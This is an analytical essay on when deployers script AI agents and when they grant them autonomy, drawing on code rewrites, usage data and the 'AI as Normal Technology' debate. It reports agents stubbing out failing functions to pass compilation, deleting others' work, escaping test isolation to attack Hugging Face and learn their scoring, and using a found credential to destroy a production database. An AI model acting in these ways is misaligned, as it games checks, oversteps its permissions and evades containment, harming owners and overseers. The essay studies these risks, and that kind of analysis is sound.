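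A company can also let a model repair the script without having it handle individual cases. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work by Posedaru and others in which a language model examined a web page, worked out the selectors and wrote code that then extracted the data without the model. If the supplier redesigned its invoices again, a model could rewrite the shop's robot overnight. The model would make only one decision, but if it mistakenly chose the subtotal, the kind of plausible error an agent makes, the robot would repeat that error on every invoice. The shop could guard against this by having the new version reread last month's invoices on the redesigned page, since the correct totals are already in its accounts.

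## Where deployers are giving agents more freedom

The shop can safely let a model rewrite its invoice robot because it can test each version away from the live accounts and discard a bad one. If conditions like these decide how much freedom deployers allow, deployers should be least likely to turn agents into scripts where results are easy to check, where people can undo what an agent does, and where the agent works on an isolated copy.

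These conditions reinforce one another. In the earlier cost comparison, the unchecked agent cost $4.00 a case and the script $2.40. If the company caught every error in time to reverse it for $10, the agent would cost $0.10 a case. But people can't reverse errors they haven't noticed, so being able to undo changes helps little without a check. Having the agent work in an isolated copy gives people time to check, because its changes have no effect until somebody accepts them.

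Programming meets all three conditions better than most other kinds of work. Programmers already have automated tests and a history of every change, and they can easily give an agent its own copy of the code. If the hypothesis is right, agents should be gaining freedom in programming first.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at list prices, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents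 ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. He therefore had a reason to present the project favourably, but he also describes a lot of what went wrong.

The port depended on Bun's existing tests, which could run unchanged on the new version because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the new code into the main codebase once every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any to get this result.

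Before any of that, other agents reviewed each change. One copy of Claude wrote the code, two more saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. In one case the reviewers caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner read much of the code, comparing old and new side by side, but he can't have read it all closely. The port added about a million lines, which would take some 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read at 500 lines an hour. So copies of one model did most of the review, and they may well miss the same mistakes. The tests are stronger evidence because people had built them up before the port began.

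Sumner mostly supervised the process. He tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then the agents got in one another's way, because several shared each copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or erased unfinished work. He had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Some of the tests could exhaust the whole machine. Sumner writes that this required "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap the tests' memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

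The agents also worked inside about 50 scripted loops, which fixed the order of writing, reviewing and correcting. Sumner could give the agents a lot of freedom within those steps because checks followed them.

The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June with few complaints.

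Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was unimpressed. By July 27 the Rust version still had no official release, and the number of open code changes proposed by Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood suspects that the $165,000 figure leaves out much of the cost. His own total of nearly $800,000 relies on a guess that spending was $10,000 a day. But he is right that "11 days" covers only the writing. Sumner had written that he was confident enough to merge the code in May but not yet to release it, and checking went on for more than two months.

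### GitHub's rewrite, one component at a time

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, including the agent's sessions, tools and model calls. The move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, said the work took about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of his time, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

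GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense, since the engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

GitHub's team replaced one component at a time in the live codebase, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. The team made the port in 128 separate changes, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Meanwhile GitHub shipped 135 releases, more than one a day. If something broke after a release, the fault was probably in a component that had just changed, and the team could restore the old one. Sumner had rejected this approach because it requires temporary code to join the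 old and new parts.

Humans reviewed the changes, but Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The 128 changes averaged 6,250 lines each, so the reviewers presumably read selectively and relied on tests for the rest.

Both projects also had an unusually good definition of success, because the new program only had to do what the old one did. Engineer's Codex points out that this makes rewrites well suited to agents, whereas a new product has no earlier version to check it against. Even so, agents rewriting a program tend to miss its undocumented behaviour.

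### A week of writing and months of checking

Anthropic moved its Messages API, the service through which customers' software reaches Claude, from Python to Rust. The main difficulty was undocumented behaviour. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). Months of verification followed, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

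Porting software is hard, but the result is easy to check if there are a million tests for it. Anthropic found a live system easier to port than to check, because customers rely on quirks that no test covers. The company used the old version as the test for the new one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences between them.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis, since the same company's models wrote both this code and Bun's quickly, and deployment was slower where checking was harder. But the stakes also differed, because a fault in the API could affect every customer at once, while a developer who dislikes the new Bun can stay on the old version. Anthropic might therefore have moved slowly on the API even with a perfect set of tests.

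### How long coding agents run unattended

Large rewrites are unusual projects run by expert teams. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked more broadly at how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It measured the length of each *turn*, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly. Unattended runs that long were still rare. Someone who gives Claude 20 instructions a day would see one about once every 50 days.

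Running time rose smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users were trusting the models they already had more, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That seems plausible, although running time is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in many beginners.

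By default, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Some of this difference may reflect the kind of people who reach 750 sessions. The data cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Tracking the same users from their first session would give stronger evidence that people loosen their oversight over time.

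Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. An interruption protects much less than an approval step, because the person has to notice the problem while the agent is still working. Noticing an hour late usually does little harm if the agent is working on a separate copy of the code, but if it is making a payment, the whole amount could be lost.

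Staff at AI companies let agents run for considerably longer. OpenAI engineers regularly see Codex work on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users know the models well and can often fix the tools around them, so other companies will probably follow more slowly.

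More recent figures mostly measure how much people use coding agents, rather than how much freedom they give them. In a study of sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but a user who approves every command could also reach that figure. The latest models are much stronger than those in either study, so the longest runs have probably become longer since.

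Deployers haven't loosened control of agents everywhere in software, either. In VentureBeat's surveys, companies became less willing over the summer of 2026 to let agents change live systems without human review. This fits the hypothesis reasonably well, because changes to a live system aren't confined to an isolated copy.

### Scripts that outlast the model they were written for

Better models give deployers another reason to loosen control. Developers often add a rule to a scaffold because a particular model kept making the same mistake, and the rule stays when they replace the model, even if the new one doesn't make that mistake.

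Suppose the model in the shop's refund workflow used to confuse order numbers with tracking numbers, so the developers added a line of code that sends any email containing two numbers to staff. A newer model never confuses them, but if 5% of emails contain two numbers, staff will still get that 5% until somebody deletes the line.

OpenAI's engineers learned a similar lesson about instructions when they put all their guidance for Codex in one large file. OpenAI reports that this failed in predictable ways, and now recommends giving the agent a map instead of a thousand-page manual. This advice concerns text the model reads, so the case for removing fixed steps needs separate evidence.

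Experiments on fixed steps have had mixed results. Schabert and Peters found that the more capable models they tested were less accurate when given a procedure one step at a time, as would be expected if the models had outgrown the fixed steps. But in Yu and colleagues' tests, the stronger model did better when it saw one part at a time. A convincing test would remove steps from a live system and compare its success rate before and after, but published comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

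A new model can also break a workflow that suited the old one. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep older models running for this reason. The refund code, for example, checks for the label "damaged". If a new model writes "damaged in transit", which is arguably more informative, the code may not recognise the label and could refuse a valid claim.

So an upgrade may lead a team to remove steps, rewrite them or stay with the old model, depending partly on how easy it is to test the changes. A team with records of a thousand past refunds and their correct outcomes can delete the two-number rule and know within hours whether accuracy fell. Being able to check results this easily makes it easier both to trust an agent and to dismantle a script. A team without such records has good reason to leave everything alone, including rules whose purpose nobody remembers.

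### The short life of Agent Builder

OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual canvas for drawing workflows, on October 6, 2025, as part of a set of tools described in *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). Ramp, a finance company, said it built a purchasing agent from a blank canvas in a few hours, and that the canvas kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page".

On June 3, 2026, less than eight months later, OpenAI announced that it was winding down the product, with November 30 as its last day. It recommended that customers move workflows that should continue as code to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers, and use Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for work better suited to instructions in ordinary language.

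When OpenAI dropped its tool for drawing scripted workflows, it advised customers either to keep the workflow and write it in code or to move to plain-language instructions. Customers who chose code may have as much scripting as before. Only those who moved to plain-language instructions are likely to have given the model more choice. Without knowing how many customers chose each option, nobody can tell whether the closure increased autonomy overall or whether it is a sign that scripted workflows are on the way out.

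OpenAI may also have had ordinary commercial reasons for closing Agent Builder. The product was still in beta at launch and competed with established workflow tools. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer said the end was clearly coming because the product had received little support after launch. OpenAI closed Evals, its product for testing agents, at the same time. It probably hadn't stopped believing in testing, so closing Agent Builder doesn't necessarily mean it had stopped believing in workflows.

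Most of the customers in that thread began rebuilding on their own servers. One had used Agent Builder for several clients and said running the backend himself would make the work uneconomic. Another got a replacement working but missed the original, which had been much easier. People with a working replacement plan are more likely to post about it, so the thread doesn't show what most customers did.

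The move may have changed who can check a workflow. A lawyer who could follow boxes and arrows may not be able to read the same procedure in Python. Agent Builder also had an approval node that could, for example, hold an email until the user approved it. A programmer can rebuild that approval step in code, but someone who replaces the workflow with written instructions has to make sure the software still enforces it, because a model may not always follow an instruction to ask first.

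Salesforce had released Agent Script four months before OpenAI's announcement. The two large vendors moved in apparently opposite directions so close together, which is a reason not to read much into either product decision.

### Cases that don't fit

Anthropic also classified about a million tool calls that customers' software made through its API. Some of the results support the hypothesis. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and nearly half were in software engineering.

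The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring for long runs. If every tool call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). These actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as emailing customers, so many runs would contain none and some would contain dozens.

One result counts against the hypothesis. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, even though complex work is usually harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. If the first explanation is right, some people grant autonomy because supervision is tedious,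 whether or not they have a good check to replace it.

A compiler is a partial exception because it is hard to write but fairly easy to test. These figures are inconclusive because they don't separate complex tasks that come with good tests from those that don't. Claude made the classifications from limited context, and human review may have taken place elsewhere in customers' systems.

Other examples suggest that the hypothesis should also account for how much harm an error does. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy. A reminder can't be unsent, but a wrong one does little harm. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored only 3.2. Cryptocurrency trading is harder to explain. Those agents scored 7.7 even though a bad trade can be both expensive and irreversible, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

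Some people keep tight control even when they have excellent checks. In February 2026, Willison (2026) highlighted the port of a JavaScript engine for Ladybird, a web browser. The engine had extensive tests, and the old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte. The developer still chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The agents produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Three months later, Bun's agents worked more than 25 times as fast, with a stronger model and a much larger budget.

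Ladybird's developer may have wanted code he understood. Tests can show a program behaves correctly today, but people still have to maintain it, and that is easier if they made the main decisions. Similar concerns might explain why, in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study, every company that used agents for bounded tasks still had a person verify the output.

Organisations also have more reason to script a job that recurs. Sumner needed to port Bun once, so it would have made no sense to work out every step in advance. A shop handles the same kind of refund thousands of times, so a script is soon worth the effort of writing it. Microsoft scripted its response to recurring network incidents largely for this reason, even though its agent could already resolve them. Easy verification can make an agent safe to use on a job and, if the job recurs often enough, also supply the evidence needed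 to replace the agent with code.

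## Does scripting slow the arrival of risky autonomy?

Companies script their agents mostly to save money, satisfy auditors and avoid embarrassing errors. Hardly any of them do it to protect society from AI, but it might have that effect anyway. If risky autonomy has to wait until thousands of banks, hospitals and shops agree to it, it may arrive slowly enough for people to prepare. The argument goes like this:

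1. Autonomy becomes dangerous only when organisations deploy it widely and give it real authority.
2. Deployers withhold that authority until a system has proved reliable.
3. They will go on withholding it as models become more capable.
4. So society gains time.

The best-known case for premises like these is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It argues that AI's effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did, and that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. The essay isn't specifically about scripted workflows.

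### Earning authority a little at a time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They hold that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a stronger model changes little until somebody puts it to work. In support of premise 2, they point to about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistics with fairly few inputs. Safety is a major reason, because testers can't anticipate every condition in which a complex model will be used.

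Their cautionary example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. This gives deployers a good reason to wait for results from live use, but it also shows that some don't, since hospitals were using the tool with that fault. The hospitals had at least limited the tool to alerting doctors, so it couldn't treat patients itself.

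The defence of premise 3 is that a system has to succeed at small jobs before anyone gives it large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and takes this so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run anything important. Self-driving cars have followed roughly this path. They took more than two decades to develop because each round of driving could expand on the last only as far as safety allowed.

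How long it takes to build such a record depends heavily on how often the system makes the decision. To be 95% confident that disastrous errors occur in fewer than one case in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 cases in a row without one. An agent that handles 5,000 refunds a day reaches that number in two months, while one that approves ten large loans a day would need about 80 years. Banks won't wait that long, so they would have to rely on the vendor's tests or on the agent's record with small loans.

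That works only if behaviour in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones. A model that could tell tests from real use might behave well until the stakes rose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model from the inside and use other AI to detect deception. They may be right that engineers can solve the problem, but premise 3 also requires deployers to know that it has been solved before they trust a system with large decisions because of its record on small ones.

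Narayanan and Kapoor later answered critics who think AI is spreading too fast for such delays to matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that anyone can get an AI tool at once, but working it into an organisation still takes time. Their original essay reported that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are now old, although having a tool is still different from relying on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. This objection is mainly about how large AI's effects will be, and it leaves the claim about delay mostly intact.

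### Agents inside the companies that build them

A company that develops AI can use its models itself without waiting for cautious customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. If a researcher spent a quarter of an eight-hour day checking the agents' work, they would have about five minutes for each hour of it. Some of that work is probably monitoring experiments, which needs little checking, but five minutes isn't long to check an hour of coding.

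The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an AI developer, OpenAI, whose agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

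This is hard to reconcile with premise 1. The agents were running in one company's test, not widely deployed, and they got access to Hugging Face's systems without anyone giving them authority over those systems. They also carried out a long series of consequential actions before people stopped them, which is close to the definition of risky autonomy.

OpenAI's response fits the normal-technology view better. The company discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an owner to respond to a misbehaving robot in much the same way. But the robot in their example fails at an errand, whereas these agents had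 already attacked another company.

Other evidence suggests that agents used inside AI developers still depend on people a good deal. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

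The remaining 12% could still be a lot of code. If a laboratory made 10,000 changes a week, 1,200 of them would go through without a person's help. The 88% also measures how much help the agents needed, not how carefully people checked their work. A researcher who tells an agent to try another approach has contributed to the change, even if she never reads the code.

By late November, Google DeepMind's message had changed. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

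Both accounts could be true. Agents may do a large share of the research while progress continues at the same rate, because the remaining problems are harder or computing power is the bottleneck. The statements also had different purposes. The October report assessed whether the model had reached the laboratory's own danger thresholds, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining why the laboratory's models were coming out faster. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report before the end of 2027 that it has crossed its alert thresholds for AI research.

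Outsiders have little evidence about how close AI research is to full automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, and that others disagree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not show how much of the research AI actually does or whether people's ability to oversee it is keeping up.

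Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Some dangers require wide deployment, such as thousands of companies relying on the same faulty agent, but others require only one developer with a lot of computing power and a poorly isolated test environment.

### Personal agents and covert use

Premise 2 describes organisations with auditors, lawyers and a reputation to lose. A person who connects an agent to her own email, files and bank account has none of these and needs nobody else's approval. The owner of a small shop is in much the same position. Both may reasonably accept an agent that works most of the time, because it saves them an hour a day and they expect its errors to be minor.

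Employees can also bypass their company's caution. Gradient Flow's *Rogue AI Agents & Productivity Paradoxes* cites a survey in which 40% of full-time programmers said they used AI covertly at work. Much of this was probably asking for help with code, so it is weak evidence about autonomy. But when executives tell surveys that their company's AI is tightly controlled, they can report only on the AI they know about.

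Restricting each personal agent to its owner's accounts is the usual reason given for thinking these agents can't do much damage, but it is less reassuring if many people use the same agent. Suppose a million people do, and each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of wiping its owner's files. If the failures are independent, about 100 people lose their files each year. If the only possible failure is a faulty update that reaches every copy at once, the expected loss is still 100 people a year, but each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all million users lose their files and otherwise nobody does.

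Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar case, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device causes catastrophic data loss. They see the concentration of power in one company as the bigger problem, and recommend decentralisation. They also accept that a failure by an inconspicuous deployer might in principle be catastrophic, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. They regard this as speculative, partly because they expect human control to remain central wherever AI makes consequential decisions. For personal agents, that expectation depends on the habits of individual owners, who have much less reason than a bank to stay vigilant.

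So the risk would depend less on how many people use personal agents than on how many of those agents can send money or messages without asking, and how many run on the same model. A careful bank has little influence over either, although its transfer limits would still stop a customer's agent from emptying an account in one go.

### Whether competition wears scripts away

Premise 3 could fail even if every deployer would prefer to be careful. If one company drops its scripts and prospers, its rivals may have to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to cut safety have been extremely common, citing examples that include garment factories, steamboats and mines. They argue that these races happen because companies can make others bear the cost of accidents, and that regulation ends them by making companies bear that cost themselves.

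They offer self-driving cars as a case where the more cautious company did better. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act because the harms were hard to trace to any product.

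A company's agent could resemble either case, depending on the error. Mistaken payments show up in the accounts, but wrongful refusals mostly go unnoticed, so a rival that refuses just as many customers at lower cost may well win. Competition will then tend to preserve spending controls but erode those that protect customers.

The strength of the pressure also depends on how much money is at stake. At the invented prices used earlier for refunds, a shop that switched from a script to a well-checked agent would save $1.50 a case, or $150,000 a year on 100,000 cases. If its sales were $50 million, that would be 0.3% of sales, hardly enough to force its rivals to follow. But in programming, a competitor whose staff insisted on approving every step would struggle to keep up if Sumner is right that Bun's agents did in 11 days what would have taken three engineers a year.

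AI developers appear to feel this pressure. Google DeepMind set up a special team to improve its models' programming after an internal assessment found Anthropic's tools better, according to TokenFeed's *Google forms elite team to catch up to the AI*. The team's goal was to turn the models into "primary developers of code". Turing Post describes Google as spending heavily to catch up on agents and moving researchers to work on them. These reports show competition over what agents can do, but not that Google removed controls from its own agents to compete.

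About 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress, Clark reports in his newsletter. Some of them evidently doubt that their employers can slow down alone, since they would otherwise have less reason to ask.

There is little sign of such a race among ordinary companies so far. VentureBeat's surveys found them becoming more cautious over the summer. Plumb reports that in August, more of them named human review than anything else as the reliability investment they expected to grow most, but its lead over monitoring tools, 30% to 26%, was too small to mean much. Clear evidence of competitive pressure would be a company that dropped its scripts because a rival without them had undercut it, and neither the surveys nor the dispute over Salesforce provides an example.

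Competition can also favour scripts. Microsoft cut its costs by writing scripts for network incidents that its agent had already solved. A rival that paid to run a model each time the same problems came up would be at a disadvantage. The pressure to drop scripts should therefore be strongest in work that changes too often to script cheaply, and weakest in routine work, where autonomy adds little.

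Authority can pass to a model even if a company keeps all its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person must approve every action, either people will approve actions without properly checking them or the design will lose out to a less safe one. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets an interview with Narayanan as predicting that chief executives will defer to AI on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. An AI adviser would take no actions itself, so there would be no steps to script, but it would in effect make many consequential choices.

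### Money for more autonomous models

Scripting might also delay risky autonomy by reducing the money available to develop it. A model that only labels the shop's emails doesn't have to be very capable. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the software company QBurst, told Business Standard that most enterprises should for now use cheaper and less capable models. If they did, developers would earn less from their strongest models and might invest less in the next ones.

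But scripted workflows still use models, and coding agents use them far more heavily. Sumner's port of Bun cost $165,000, which would cover the model steps in 16.5 million scripted refunds at an assumed cent each. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of model time a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth use more than $7,000 worth a day.

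OpenAI's researchers and Sumner were all using their own companies' models, so none of this is revenue, but it suggests how much other software companies might pay if agents were equally useful to them. Only a breakdown of AI developers' sales by type of work could show whether coding already makes up for the sales they lose because banks and shops are cautious.

Some of the investment doesn't depend on current sales. A Google DeepMind executive described the company's unprecedented capital spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement (*Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*). An investor who shares that view has reason to keep spending even if every bank scripts its agents.

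Computing power freed from one use also tends to go to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If weak demand from companies left developers with spare chips, they might similarly use them for their own research. Scripting at banks and shops would then have moved some of the risk to the developers, where agents work with fewer fixed steps.

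### How much time, and for which risks

How much scripting delays a disaster depends on where the danger mainly comes from. Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance per year of starting with an agent at an ordinary company and another 2% chance of starting with one at an AI developer. The expected wait is about 25 years (1/0.04). If scripting cuts the companies' share to 0.5%, the wait rises to 40 years. But if the developers' share is 10% instead of 2%, the same cut extends the wait only from 8.3 years to 9.5. These rates are invented, but they show why people who agree about how companies behave can disagree about how much scripting helps.

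The argument is strongest for accidents in lending, medicine and large payments, where errors are serious and outsiders inspect the work. Deployers in these fields have strong reasons to withhold authority from agents, and a track record on rare, large decisions takes years to build. For small, frequent decisions such as refunds, the delay may be only months, and ending it too early does modest harm. In programming, scripting causes little delay, because companies already let agents run for long periods where tests can check the results.

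Scripting gives almost no protection from dangers that begin inside an AI developer, which depend on how well that developer contains and monitors its own agents. Nor does it delay deliberate misuse, because a criminal has no reason to add an approval step to his own agent and a bank can't make him add one. The bank's own scripts can still help by giving his agent less to exploit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse belong with potential targets like the bank. Their essay leaves out military AI, so its account of cautious deployers can't be extended to armies without separate evidence.

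Even where scripting delays risky autonomy, the delay helps only if people use the time. If employers' caution delays autonomous hiring systems by two years, the EU's postponement of its rules for such systems alone uses up 16 of those 24 months.

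## How scripted deployment changes the risks of later autonomy

A company that uses scripted agents for two years connects models to its records and money during that time. If it later lets a model work without a script, the passwords, permissions and habits of supervision from those years are already in place. Some of these make a more autonomous agent more dangerous, while others make it easier to control.

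### Credentials that outlive the script

The shop's refund script needs a *credential*, a kind of password that lets one program use another. Suppose the shop's bank issues only one kind, which can pay any amount to anyone. This hardly matters while the script uses it, because the script's code prevents payments above $100. If the shop replaces the script with an agent that uses the same credential, the $100 limit disappears, even though nobody has changed a permission.

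In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a credential failed. It searched other files and found a credential that Crane had created for managing web addresses, which had more power than anyone at the company realised. The agent used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were on the same volume.

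Crane blames the hosting company, Railway, for giving every credential full powers. He has an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, but Railway's response supports him on this point. According to Tom's Hardware, the company recovered the data, made such deletions reversible for 48 hours and began reassessing what each credential can do.

The cause of a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. The Financial Times, citing four employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage. Its sources said AI tools had the same permissions as staff but their output didn't get the usual approval, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected" and that AI autonomy wasn't the cause. Amazon adds that badly configured access can cause trouble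 with any developer tool.

Any company with old software has old credentials left in its systems, whether or not it ever scripted a model, which is a fair reason to doubt that scripting creates a special danger. But an autonomous agent can go looking for those credentials, as PocketOS's agent did, while a script can't.

Running a workflow can also lead a company to set better permissions. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gives its agent only the permissions of the person using it. Another lets its agent reach live systems only through a software layer that hides their details. These limits still apply if the agent later chooses its own steps, as would a $100 limit built into the shop's refund tool.

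### Three approval steps in one year

A model can gain authority without any new tools or credentials. Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess household claims, and code pays what the model proposes after three clerks approve. The first clerk confirms that the policy covers the damage, the second confirms the amount, and the third releases the payment. Over a year, the insurer drops all three approval steps, so the code now pays whatever the model proposes.

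Each month 2,000 claims arrive, and the model proposes a wrong payment on 40 of them. Three clerks review the claims in turn. Each clerk sees the whole file and stops half of the wrong payments that reach them, so five a month get past all three.

| Step dropped | What the insurer measured | What it didn't measure | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: cover | The clerk approved 99% of claims; an audit of 100 claims found no errors | How many errors this clerk missed and the other two caught | 5 before, 10 after |
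| July: amount | The clerk approved 99%; customers would get their money two days sooner | Losses from the March change that hadn't come to light yet | 10 before, 20 after |
| November: payment | The clerk approved 99%; complaints hadn't risen | Whether anything else would stop an error | 20 before, 40 after |

The first remaining clerk always receives 2,000 claims, including 40 wrong payments, and stops 20 of them, so the approval rate is 99% every time. Managers see the same reassuring figure at each decision, while the number of wrong payments doubles. No one looks at the claims the model wrongly refused.

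The audit is too small to reveal the problem. Even in October, when 20 wrong payments a month get through, a check of 100 claims has a 37% chance of finding none of them. To have a good chance of detecting the first rise, from five wrong payments a month to ten, the insurer would need to check roughly 9,400 claims from before the change and as many from after it, which is nearly five months' worth each. Errors also surface slowly. Pan and colleagues note that developers of insurance agents get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses. A mistake made in April may not come to light until August, when two steps have been removed and nobody can tell which one would have stopped it.

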